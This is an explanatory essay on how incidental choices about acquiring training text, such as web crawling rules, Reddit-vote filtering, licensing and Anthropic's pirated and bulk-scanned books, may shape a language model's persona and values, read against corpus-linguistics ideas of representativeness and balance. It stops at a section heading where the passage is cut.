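# How Contingent Data Acquisition Choices Shape a Language Model's Values and Persona

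## How a language model is made, and where the choice of text comes in

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing writing, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, and forum threads. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and releases the result as an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Besides differing in skill, some assistants are warmer or more guarded than others, and two assistants from different developers may favor different choices when a student asks whether to take the safe job or the interesting one.

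Such differences may come from what the developers intended, but they may also come from the training text. Developers train on the text they can get, which depends largely on price, copyright law, technical access and habit, and often nobody asks how it will affect the model's character. How much these incidental factors explain the values and manner of finished assistants is an open question, and posing it properly takes some knowledge of how developers build a model.

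### From raw text to an assistant

Few developers publish the whole process, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, does the same for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. (Most of the K2 models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.) Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's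 weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In the K2 Team's description, each token is a label for the context before it, so a single page supplies hundreds of training examples. The loss is calculated the same way whatever the merit of the text, whether it is a forum insult or a judge's opinion.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that the developer has assembled. The Olmo 3 models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the largest K2 model on 15.1 trillion.

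Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction for a shorter period on more selected text, usually with extra mathematics, code and worked instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under two per cent of its pretraining total, while the largest K2 model's used 1.9 trillion, more than a tenth of its pretraining total. After midtraining, the model is still a base model, which continues any document you give it and has no fixed role.

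Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer typically begins with demonstrations, example requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add pairs of better and worse answers, which train the model to produce the better kind. They also add reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of base training and about nine of post-training. The division between base model and assistant is not sharp. The Olmo 3 and K2 teams both put instruction-style material into midtraining, and the K2 Team also put some into pretraining, so a base model is not an untouched sample of human writing.

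### Where text enters

An acquisition choice is a decision to obtain, or not to obtain, a body of text for training, and every later step works with the text that results. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added scientific PDFs that their own crawler had gathered without bypassing paywalls, code from GitHub, and a copy of Wikipedia from the institute's earlier corpus. A linguist assembling a corpus to study a language would instead begin with a sampling frame (the list of texts to draw from) and a balance (the proportions of different kinds of text).

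Filtering comes next and removes most of the text. The Olmo 3 web collection began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short pages and languages other than English cut it to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original. A small classifier then graded each page for quality. The team had trained it on examples of good text that included simple explanations from a question-and-answer forum and conversations with chatbots, so a page's grade depended partly on how much it resembled a helpful explainer's answer. They took most of that recipe from an earlier dataset, so a choice that has some effect on a model's manner can pass from one project to the next by habit.

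Last comes weighting. The data mixture is the set of shares of training tokens that come from each source, and it need not follow the sources' natural sizes. Olmo 3's code collection held 137 billion tokens but supplied 409 billion tokens of training, because the model saw much of it several times. Giving a source a larger share than its size would give it is called upsampling. With w for a source's share and L for the model's average loss on that source, pretraining as a whole makes this sum as small as it can:

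w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Acquisition matters separately from the later steps because a source the developer never obtained has a share of zero in the formula, and weighting cannot raise it. The share of a source the developer does hold is also limited. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any category of text more than about four to seven times. Under that limit, a 20-billion-token archive could fill at most 140 billion tokens of a six-trillion-token run, a little over two per cent.

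Developers choose these shares carefully, but not to shape the model's character. The K2 Team compared three candidate mixtures by training dozens of small models on each and using the results to predict how large models would score on thirteen benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and truthfulness, and none of them measures personality or political leaning.

A growing share of the text is synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote it, including about ten trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data. Choosing which model writes the text is therefore also an acquisition choice, because that model's habits end up in the data. For example, 73% of the programming tasks that one such model wrote ended with "Good luck!". The team was able to remove this because it was a fixed phrase at the end of a document, but a habit of tone would be harder to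 spot.

### Persona and values as things to measure

Research on a language model's "character" can proceed without settling whether there is someone inside the machine, as the word suggests. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares such talk to saying that a phone "thinks" its owner is in the car park, which is useful shorthand and doesn't commit the speaker to any view of the phone's inner nature. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, go further and treat the assistant as a character that the network has learned to simulate, somewhat as an author models the people in a novel. They leave open whether there is any agency behind the character.

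Here, a persona is the set of traits, values and manner that stay constant across what one speaker, or one assistant, says. This definition follows *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which adds that what stays constant is the way behaviour responds to the situation. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, and an assistant can be curt about code and gentle about grief without being inconsistent.

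A model's values are its consistent tendencies, shown in its answers and actions, to favour some outcomes or positions over others. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) similarly define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. They judge this from patterns in the output and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) makes explicit that, under this approach, a claim that a model has a trait is only as good as the behavioural test that defines the trait.

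Minder and colleagues describe a dilemma in which an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them or conceal them so that patients keep getting the drug. The researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each option, shuffling the order in case the model prefers whichever comes first. Repeating this over many dilemmas produces a ranking of the model's values, which might place truthfulness above care or the reverse.

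Asking the model directly is a weaker method. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that a model's description of its own behaviour is mostly a generic description of AI assistants. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that the values models report poorly predict what they recommend. A questionnaire score does measure how a model answers questionnaires, but claims about how it behaves need to be tested by observing its behaviour.

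### What makes a choice contingent

A contingent choice is a choice about acquiring data that could easily have gone differently and that the developer made without the model's character in mind. Declining a dataset because it cost too much is an example, but removing hateful text to make the assistant kinder is not, because that choice is meant to shape the model's character.

Larch, an invented developer, has assembled most of a six-trillion-token corpus and wants another 100 billion tokens of good English. It can license the archive of a large discussion forum or buy scanned books from the stock of a failed publisher. The forum's licence costs three times what Larch has budgeted, so Larch buys the books, and nobody at the meeting mentions what the assistant will be like.

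In the counterfactual, the forum drops its price a week earlier and Larch licenses the archive. Everything else stays the same, including the architecture (the design of the network), the remaining text and the post-training. The choice's effect on the assistant's character is the difference between this assistant and the one Larch actually has. The model trained on the forum might be quicker to disagree, or freer with personal advice. But 100 billion tokens is less than two per cent of the run, so it is also possible that no test could tell the two apart and that the choice, though contingent, made no difference.

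Training has a fixed budget of tokens, so the comparison is between using some of those tokens for forum text and using them for books. The counterfactual must also keep everything before the decision the same. A company that would have paid any price for forum text might well post-train its assistant differently too, so comparing Larch with that company would mix up two causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) makes the corresponding point about causes in general, that the past stays fixed until about the moment of the imagined change.

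Suppose Larch would have downloaded another collection of books if the purchase had fallen through. Its assistant would then have turned out bookish either way. The assistant's manner comes from the books Larch bought, but it does not depend on Larch having bought them. Philosophers call this preemption, and their stock example is an assassin whose partner would have fired if she had not. Preemption is a realistic possibility for training data because the web holds many copies of most things. Some of the forum's threads may already be in Common Crawl, in which case Larch's refusal to pay kept out less text than it seemed to.

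Chance also affects the model, because a training run starts from random weights and reads its text in random order. One number, the seed, fixes both, and two runs on the same text with different seeds give somewhat different models. The comparison should therefore take the mean score on a trait over several runs with the books, subtract the mean over several runs with the forum, and set the difference against the spread among runs that differ only in seed. Similarly, in the philosophical account of chancy causes, a cause need only make its effect much more probable than it would otherwise have been.

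### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Experiments can establish that training on a different kind of text gives a model measurably different traits or values. This is a general causal claim, like the claim that smoking causes cancer. The method for testing it is ablation, which means training otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) offers a template. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI systems they saw before going through the same post-training. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so repeating every condition with several seeds takes a lot of computing time.

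Ablation alone cannot establish that differences between developers' data explain differences between their models, because an experimenter can vary the text far more than any two real corpora differ. Supporting that claim also requires knowing what the developers' corpora contain, how much they differ in the relevant kind of text, and whether a difference of that size produces a gap as large as the one between the finished assistants.

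Any attempt to trace a model's character to the choice of training text also has to consider other causes. The most obvious is post-training, since each developer picks its own demonstrations and rewards its own idea of a good answer. How much this overrides the base model has to be measured. Even models with identical recipes differ by chance when their random seeds differ. Architecture may also have its own effect, which can be studied with pairs like the K2 Team's dense and sparse models, which are similar in total size and were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. Finally, text that all developers share, such as the bulk of Common Crawl, could be the strongest influence on character without explaining any of the differences between models. It may give every assistant the same trait, which could then be mistaken for the result of one company's choice.

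Finally, someone may claim that a particular choice caused a particular difference, for example that one assistant is more formal than another because Larch would not pay for the forum. Such a claim can be impossible to establish even if the other two are true, just as knowing that smoking causes cancer does not reveal what caused one patient's tumour. Establishing it requires a record of what the developer obtained, what else was on offer, why it chose as it did, and how much of each source survived filtering and weighting. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, point out that naming Common Crawl as a source leaves open which of its material a developer selected and how it transformed that material. Given such a record, a researcher could retrain the model with the rejected source in place of the purchased one, or use data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which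 training texts caused a given output. Attribution covers only text the model was trained on, so it cannot score the forum archive that Larch left out.

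## What corpus linguistics requires of a sample of language

Corpus linguists study language by counting and comparing features in large collections of real text and transcribed speech. Nobody can collect a whole language, so they have to choose a part to represent the rest, a problem that Larch's buyers never discussed. Any oddity in that part can end up in the dictionaries and grammars that rely on it. Much later work on how to choose starts from *Representativeness in corpus design* (Biber, 1993).

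Biber thought other questions came before sample size, although researchers at the time tended to think first about how many texts to collect and how many words to take from each. He defined a sample as representative to the extent that it "includes the full range of variability in a population", which nobody can judge before deciding what the population is.

### From population to sample

The target population is the whole body of language that a corpus should represent. To define it, a compiler sets a boundary and then lists the kinds of text inside. For English published in the United States in 1961, the boundary excludes private letters, conversation and anything printed in 1960, and the texts inside include news reports, sermons and detective novels. The textbook unit *Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints the part of the paper where Biber complains that compilers often skip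 this step, which leaves no way to judge the quality of their sample.

After defining the population, the compiler needs a sampling frame, which is a list of texts to draw from, such as a library catalogue. The frame should match the population but rarely does so exactly. Speech has no such catalogue, and people add to the population every time they talk.

The compiler then divides the population into strata, which are groups of similar texts such as news and fiction, and samples each one separately. This ensures that the sample includes science fiction, which a simple random draw from everything in print could miss. Two news reports usually resemble each other more than a news report resembles a novel, so much of the variation in a language lies between the groups. Fixing the number of texts from each group therefore reduces the effect of chance on how much of that variation the sample captures.

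Within each stratum, the compiler selects texts at random so that personal taste doesn't affect the final choice. Biber recommended that the compiler then measure how linguistic features vary in a pilot corpus, revise the design, collect more texts and measure again. A corpus can include every kind of text and still hold too few of each to show how a feature such as the past tense varies among them.

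It is hard to test a sample against its population when researchers can't observe the whole population. *Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness* (Gray, Egbert and Biber, 2017) describes two methods. The first is to draw samples in several ways from a population that is available in full, and compare each sample with the whole. Wikipedia is a rare example of such a population, because anyone can download all of it (about 5.3 million articles when the paper was written). The second method, for other populations, is to split an existing corpus into random parts and check whether features are spread similarly across them. Because all the parts come from the same sampling frame, they can agree closely even if they all lack the same kind of text.

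### How much of each kind

After dividing a population into strata, corpus designers must decide how many texts to take from each, which is the question of balance. A proportional design matches each stratum's share of the population. Biber argued against using this design to describe a language, because most language is everyday conversation. A proportional corpus would consist largely of conversation, with little law, science or fiction, and so would miss much of the range that a description has to cover.

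On an imaginary island, conversation makes up 90% of the words people hear or read, news 8% and fiction 2%. A linguist there can collect 300 texts of equal length and wants to know how common passive verbs are. The last column gives the true rate of passive verbs in each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Share of population | Proportional design | Equal strata | Passives per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
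| Conversation | 90% | 270 texts | 100 texts | 2 |
| News | 8% | 24 texts | 100 texts | 12 |
| Fiction | 2% | 6 texts | 100 texts | 5 |

The proportional corpus gives an average of about 2.9 passives per 1,000 words, and the equal one gives 6.3. Only the first figure describes what an islander typically encounters, because nobody on the island encounters the three kinds of text in equal amounts. But the equal corpus is far better for learning about fiction, because it has 100 fiction texts instead of six, which makes the chance error in its estimate for fiction about a quarter as large. The linguist can also recover the 2.9 from the equal corpus by multiplying each stratum's rate by its true share and adding the results, if someone knows the shares.

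The textbook chapter *Representativeness, balance and sampling* favors making the number of texts in each category proportional to that category's frequency or weight in the population, but concedes that these proportions are hard to determine and calls any claim of balance largely "an act of faith". Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, argues that an unlimited population has no correct proportions at all. Sinclair reports that estimates of the best share for speech range from 50% to 90%, and that the higher figures rest on a guess about how much speech people experience.

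The shares also depend on whether the linguist counts the language people receive or the language they produce. Atkins, Clear and Ostler draw this distinction in a 1992 paper that appears beside Biber's in *Corpus representativeness and balance*. A tabloid newspaper has a handful of writers and millions of readers, so it makes up a large share of the language people receive but very little of what they produce. If the island's linguist counted what people produce, news and fiction would have almost no share, since very few islanders write either.

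### Two libraries in Providence

The first well-known computer corpus of American English came from Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. In *Manual of Information*, Francis and Kucera (1964) describe its 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, all from prose printed in the United States in 1961. For most categories, they treated the holdings of two local libraries, the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum, as the population to sample. For newspapers, they used a list of those the New York Public Library kept on microfilm and added the *Providence Journal*. Some of the magazines came from a large second-hand shop in New York.

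A book from 1961 that neither library had acquired therefore had almost no chance of entering the corpus. The librarians presumably bought books for their readers, not for a future table of word frequencies, so their purchases were contingent choices in the terms used for training data.

The balance of categories came from a conference in February 1963. The six participants each gave an opinion on how many samples every category should have, and Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and later made a few changes. The finished corpus has 88 samples from the press, 126 of fiction and humour, 80 of learned writing and none of speech. It leaves out plays and any fiction passage that is more than half dialogue.

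Francis and Kucera were open about all this. They put "Edited" in the corpus's title and explained that "Standard" made no claim about standard English. But these qualifications were lost as others used the corpus. Its word counts appeared in 1967 in the book *Computational Analysis of Present-Day American English*, and Sketch Engine's *Brown corpus*, a page for users of a corpus search tool, still introduces the corpus as a "Corpus of American English". Anyone who used the book's tables to look up a word's frequency in American English got its frequency in a sample drawn mostly from two libraries in Providence. That may have distorted the counts for common words very little, but there is no way to tell from the corpus alone.

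Researchers in Britain and Norway built the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus as a British counterpart to Brown. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, report that they drew books from the cumulated index of the British National Bibliography and periodicals from *Willing's Press Guide*. Both are published catalogues that cover the whole country, and Biber judged this sampling frame more representative of what was in print than Brown's. To catch books that the bibliography had listed late, the team sampled from an index covering five years, and had to discard about 70% of the titles it drew because they were not from 1961.

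The press guide listed magazines that had already closed, and it entered some titles under four or five headings, which would have given them extra chances of selection. The team also could not find many of the small magazines in any library. It therefore sampled mainly from the more general headings, and acknowledged that this biased the corpus toward major periodicals.

To make the two corpora comparable, the compilers copied Brown's fifteen categories and matched its number of samples exactly in twelve of them. The other three (hobbies, popular lore and essays) differ by two to four samples. The averaged opinions of six people in Providence thus determined how many westerns and sermons would represent British English. The American corpus's successor for the 1990s followed the original even more closely, using publications similar in content and style, according to VARIENG's *Sampling techniques*.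 Copying a design makes differences between countries or decades easier to see, but it also carries forward the first corpus's choices, much as the Olmo 3 team's filter carried forward an earlier dataset's standard for good text.

### Where a sample can go wrong, and who reports it

Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) reorganise Biber's procedure around the purpose of the research, and argue that a corpus is representative only for a particular goal. They separate domain considerations, about which texts belong in the corpus, from distribution considerations, about whether there are enough texts to measure a given linguistic feature. For the domain considerations, the researcher describes the full domain, chooses an operational domain that can be sampled, and checks each stage against the one before.

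In Providence, choosing texts with random numbers kept the corpus fairly close to the libraries' holdings, so the gap between the operational domain and the sample was probably small. The gap between American publishing and the two libraries' holdings could have been much larger, and more careful random selection would not have narrowed it.

Linguists often do not report these details. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting* (Hashimoto and Nelson, 2024) examined 709 uses of corpora in articles published in three specialist journals between 2010 and 2019. In 103 cases the article did not define the population, although the coders accepted even vague definitions, and in 409 it did not give a sampling method. Some of these corpora are well documented elsewhere, but for 307 of the 440 that earlier studies had used, the article did not refer readers to any further information.

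Reuse makes this more serious. The British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, accounted for at least 67 of the 709 uses, and Hashimoto and Nelson point out that any skew in it recurs in every study that relies on it. They suggest that researchers may eventually be learning more about that sample than about British English.

### Whether size makes design unnecessary

Biber's paper includes a formula for the number of texts a corpus needs:

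n = s² ÷ (e ÷ t)²

The number of texts a researcher needs is s² ÷ (e ÷ t)², where s is the standard deviation of a feature's rate from text to text, e is the error the researcher will tolerate, and t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In Biber's pilot texts, nouns averaged 180.5 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 35.6. To estimate that average to within 5%, or about 9 nouns, a researcher needs 35.6² ÷ (9.03 ÷ 1.96)², which is about 60 texts. Conditional clauses averaged only 2.5 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. Estimating their average to within 5% takes about 1,190 texts, so a corpus large enough to measure nouns can be much too small to measure conditional clauses.

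Dictionary makers have the strongest reasons to want a large corpus, because most words are rare. Sinclair notes that 35,065 of the 69,002 different word forms in the Brown corpus occur only once, while even an outline description of a word takes at least twenty examples. The lexicographer Patrick Hanks similarly argues in *The Impact of Corpora on Dictionaries* that a million-word corpus lacks some ordinary words and is too small to measure which words tend to occur together. Gray and colleagues say that earlier works by both men treat size as the most important part of corpus design.

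The reply is that more text from a skewed frame keeps the skew. The expected squared error of an average from a random sample is roughly

b² + s² ÷ n

where b is the gap between the average in the frame and the average in the population. Collecting more texts shrinks the second term and leaves b alone. Suppose the island's linguist samples only the library, which holds equal amounts of news and fiction. The estimate will settle at 8.5 passives per 1,000 words, against a true figure of 2.9. With a hundred times as many texts, the chance error falls to a tenth and the answer is still 8.5.

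More text helps if it comes from new sources, because that expands the sampling frame. This is probably why large corpora often seem to balance themselves. But *Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls the assumption that they do "arguably unwarranted", with reason, since a compiler can also add millions of words from the same few newspapers.

A larger sample also limits how much a few texts can distort the counts. Davies (2023), who built the billion-word Corpus of Contemporary American English, found "gall bladder" and "bile acid" among the 35 most common noun pairs in the academic part of the British National Corpus. Many of the medical terms in that part come from a handful of texts. The academic section of Davies's own corpus has more than 26,000 articles, so a few texts can distort its counts much less.

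Egbert and colleagues had complained that the American corpus contains no emails, text messages or workplace talk. Davies replied that it was never presented as covering the whole language, and that its results agree with those of many other corpora. Such agreement is good evidence against accidental errors but weaker evidence against omissions, because corpora that leave out the same things will agree anyway. Davies says the American corpus began with the same four genres as the older Longman corpus, one of the corpora it agrees with.

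Hardly anyone now argues that size alone makes a corpus adequate. Hanks once praised Davies for being "untroubled by reservations" about balance, but Davies called the remark a cheap shot and insisted that he did care about it. Sinclair emphasizes large corpora but also tells compilers to aim for representativeness and to record the reasons for their choices.

### What carries over to training data

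Sinclair's definition of a corpus covers only text that someone has selected to represent a language for research, so it excludes a model's training text. The nearest category in corpus linguistics is the "opportunistic" corpus, which *Data collection regimes* describes as simply the data that could be gathered for a task.

The larger difficulty is that people don't agree on what population a training corpus should represent. It might represent everything written in English, everything people read, or the requests that users will eventually make. Each would require different proportions of text, and developers don't need to choose among them because their goal is a model that performs well. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicted benchmark scores. A faithful sample of the island's language would be nine-tenths conversation, and a model trained on it would probably be poor at programming.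 Calling a training corpus unrepresentative is therefore a criticism only if the critic says what it should represent and why.

Sinclair holds that corpus compilers should choose texts for their role in a community, such as serving as a newspaper or a sermon, and never for the language they contain. Otherwise compilers will "discover" patterns that their own selection created. Developers break this rule when they use quality filters, which deliberately select text by its language. That is reasonable if the aim is a capable model, but a helpful, explanatory tone in the filtered text is then partly a result of the filtering and cannot count as a finding about how people write online.

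The theory is still useful for finding where a difference between two training corpora arose. If one developer has less fiction than another because it gave fiction a smaller share, upsampling can reverse the difference, within the limits on repetition. Upsampling cannot help if the fiction was never in the sampling frame, whether that frame was a web crawl or a failed publisher's stock. In survey terms, a text with a one-in-ten chance of selection can be counted ten times to compensate, but no multiplier can compensate for a chance of zero. You cannot tell from the size of a training corpus who wrote the documents or whose writing is missing.

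A case from dictionary making resembles the question about models. Around 1980, a sponsor of the corpus that preceded the Bank of English, a large British collection, asked for plenty of "good writing", and the compilers included a substantial amount of literary fiction. The corpus was meant to help people learn English, but when Sinclair's team began to write a grammar from it, verbs such as *wail*, *bark* and *grin* were too prominent as ways to introduce speech, because novelists use them this way and learners have little need to. The team could trace the excess to the fiction and roughly correct for it because they had documented what was in the corpus and why.

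That diagnosis was possible partly because a word count comes straight from the text. If a tenth of a corpus is novels, anyone can calculate how much the novels' verbs add to the total. A language model's manner is not an average of its sources in this sense. Adding quarrelsome forum threads to a corpus increases the number of quarrels in it, but whether the model then quarrels more depends on how it is trained on them.

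## How developers come to hold the text they train on

Arguments on a forum can affect a model only if its developer has obtained the forum's text. Developers get text by crawling the web, following links that forum users picked, downloading pirate libraries, buying printed books in bulk, signing licences, using archives that are free to copy, and keeping what people write on their own platforms. Each route draws from a different set of texts, and the people who shaped that set often had no interest in language models.

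### Crawling the web

Most developers begin with Common Crawl, the public archive that Olmo 3's web text came from. According to Common Crawl's blog, 64% of the 47 language models that the Mozilla Foundation examined in 2024 used at least one filtered version of the archive. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied over 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, collects the links on it and adds them to a list of pages to visit. The list grows faster than the crawler can work through it, so the operator needs a rule for what comes next. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily people could reach a site by following links from other sites. The score of a site x is

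H(x) = the sum, over every other site y, of 1 ÷ d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If no path leads from y to x, y adds nothing. A newspaper that three sites link to directly, and that four more reach in two steps, scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. A blog whose only link comes from a site that nobody links to scores 1. Common Crawl visits high-scoring sites more often, so more of their pages end up in its archives.

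Developers therefore sample from the well-linked part of the web. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) points out that links reflect commercial incentives, language and the history of the web, so selecting by centrality can under-represent regions whose sites link to each other less. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler limited to a tenth of the available pages. It reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk and .de) when it took sites in order of centrality, and 422 when it took them in random order.

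Centrality is also a weak guide to which pages developers keep. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, scored pages with ten classifiers that predict how useful a text will be for training. Crawling by centrality gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling at random, while a crawler with perfect information would have gathered four to eight times as many. A simple alternative did much better at deciding how deeply to crawl each site. Fetching three pages from every site, and then more from the sites whose samples scored well, gathered up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling all sites to the same depth.

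Ostendorff estimates that in a crawl from early 2024, Common Crawl missed 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already had. This estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones. Many of the missed pages belonged to news publishers and scholarly repositories, and sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of them despite being about 6% of all sites. Because a formula based on links affected which pages were collected, the crawl may have given models less British journalism to train on than it could have.

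Ostendorff considers the mismatch expected because Common Crawl set out to provide a broad sample of the web for many kinds of user. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl also deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it. A developer that downloads the archive inherits these decisions and can only remove text afterwards.

### Links that forum users chose

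OpenAI collected text differently for GPT-2, its 2019 model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. They took every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three karma, which is roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against it. In a passage reproduced in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, they explain that filtering a full web scrape by hand would have been "exceptionally expensive". They used karma as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

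WebText drew on whatever Reddit users had shared and liked. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, it covered posts up to December 2017 and left out Wikipedia, which OpenAI already had as a separate dataset. OpenAI's researchers chose the site and the threshold to save money, and the users whose votes selected the pages did not know they were choosing training text. A threshold of two or five would have served the same purpose. WebText's influence outlasted GPT-2 because other researchers rebuilt it as a public dataset called OpenWebText, and some later used OpenWebText as a standard of good writing.

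### Anthropic's books

A lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has produced an unusually full record of how the company acquired books. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in August 2024. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic first got books from pirate libraries, which held whatever volunteers had uploaded. In early 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. He downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June, and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. A judge found that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but wanted to avoid what its chief executive,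 Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic then became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but also grew wary of the legal risk of using pirated ones. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. The judge thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued the conversations, since another technology company soon signed one with a major publisher.

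Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, in an effort Anthropic called Project Panama. Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time from sellers such as Better World Books and told a scanning firm to expect between 500,000 and two million books over six months, according to Saueurs's *Project Panama*. Contractors sliced off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the paper. The project cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Tech Brew's *Fahrenheit AI*, and Anthropic had also considered buying from libraries and The Strand, a New York bookshop. The titles it got would have depended partly on what earlier readers had bought and later given up.

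This strange procedure made legal sense because, under American law, the buyer of a book can largely do as they like with that copy, as Landymore explains in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission. The judge also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan only replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had owned, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of 500,000 works.

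### What Anthropic wanted the books to do

Most publicly known acquisition decisions were based on cost, law or benchmark scores. In a January 2023 document, however, an Anthropic co-founder theorized that books could teach models "how to write well" instead of mimicking "low quality internet speak", according to a Washington Post report reposted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan*. The document is a rare record of a developer seeking a kind of text for its effect on a model's manner. The District Court also found that Anthropic came to prize books for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". The sponsor of the corpus that preceded the Bank of English had asked for "good writing" too, and the resulting corpus contained too many verbs typical of novelists.

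Style was one motive, but Saueurs reports that Anthropic's planners also hoped to avoid model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on text that other models wrote. Because someone did have the model's style in mind, the decision to seek out books was not fully contingent. The choices that followed were much more contingent. Anthropic pirated books to save trouble, stopped looking for licences when the emails tapered off, and then bought whatever was available in bulk.

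Nobody has published a measurement of how the scanned books affected Claude. Anthropic's engineers compared models trained on more books, fewer books and different books, but the court's order does not include the results, and the stated goal was better performance for paying customers. The company handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of several data mixtures, then took it back. Each mixture contained only a fraction of the scanned books. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year before Turvey started buying books, so the scanned books could not have contributed to how well the first version wrote.

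How the pirated books were used is unclear. Landymore reports that Anthropic denied training any of its commercial models on them, but the judge found that portions of all three pirate collections had been used to train various models. Both could be true if those models weren't commercial, but they aren't identified in the public record.

### Licences, free archives and company platforms

A licence gives a developer text that other developers may not have. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly barred others, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Text acquired this way comes only from publishers willing to sell, and negotiators on both sides decide what the developer gets.

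Developers and publishers seldom disclose licence prices. The Anthropic settlement is only a rough guide to their possible scale, because it paid for past piracy rather than for permission. At the settlement rate of $3,000 a work, a million books would cost $3 billion. Buying millions of used books for tens of millions of dollars works out at roughly ten dollars each, so a licence could cost far less than the settlement rate and still cost more than a used copy.

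Developers can reduce copyright risk by using text that anyone may copy. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 211 billion tokens built this way, from sources including patents, company filings, scientific papers, government websites and openly licensed code. Copyright law and the authors who chose open licences determine what such a corpus can include. These sources contain plenty of official and technical prose but little natural conversation, so the team added a lot of synthetic dialogue and reasoning. A decision about legal risk therefore increased the amount of machine-written text, along with any habits of the models that generated it. Older books are also free to copy once their copyright expires, which in the United States currently applies to books published through 1930.

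A company that runs a social network or a chatbot already holds what its users write there. The pool of writers is the platform's users, and the company probably built or bought the platform for reasons unrelated to training. Competitors may be unable to get the same text at any price. Chats can also include pages that site owners meant to keep out of training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that some sites block OpenAI's training crawler but admit the one that fetches pages to answer a user's question. The fetched text may then appear in a conversation, and a company that trains on conversations would train on that text too.

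### Sites that refuse

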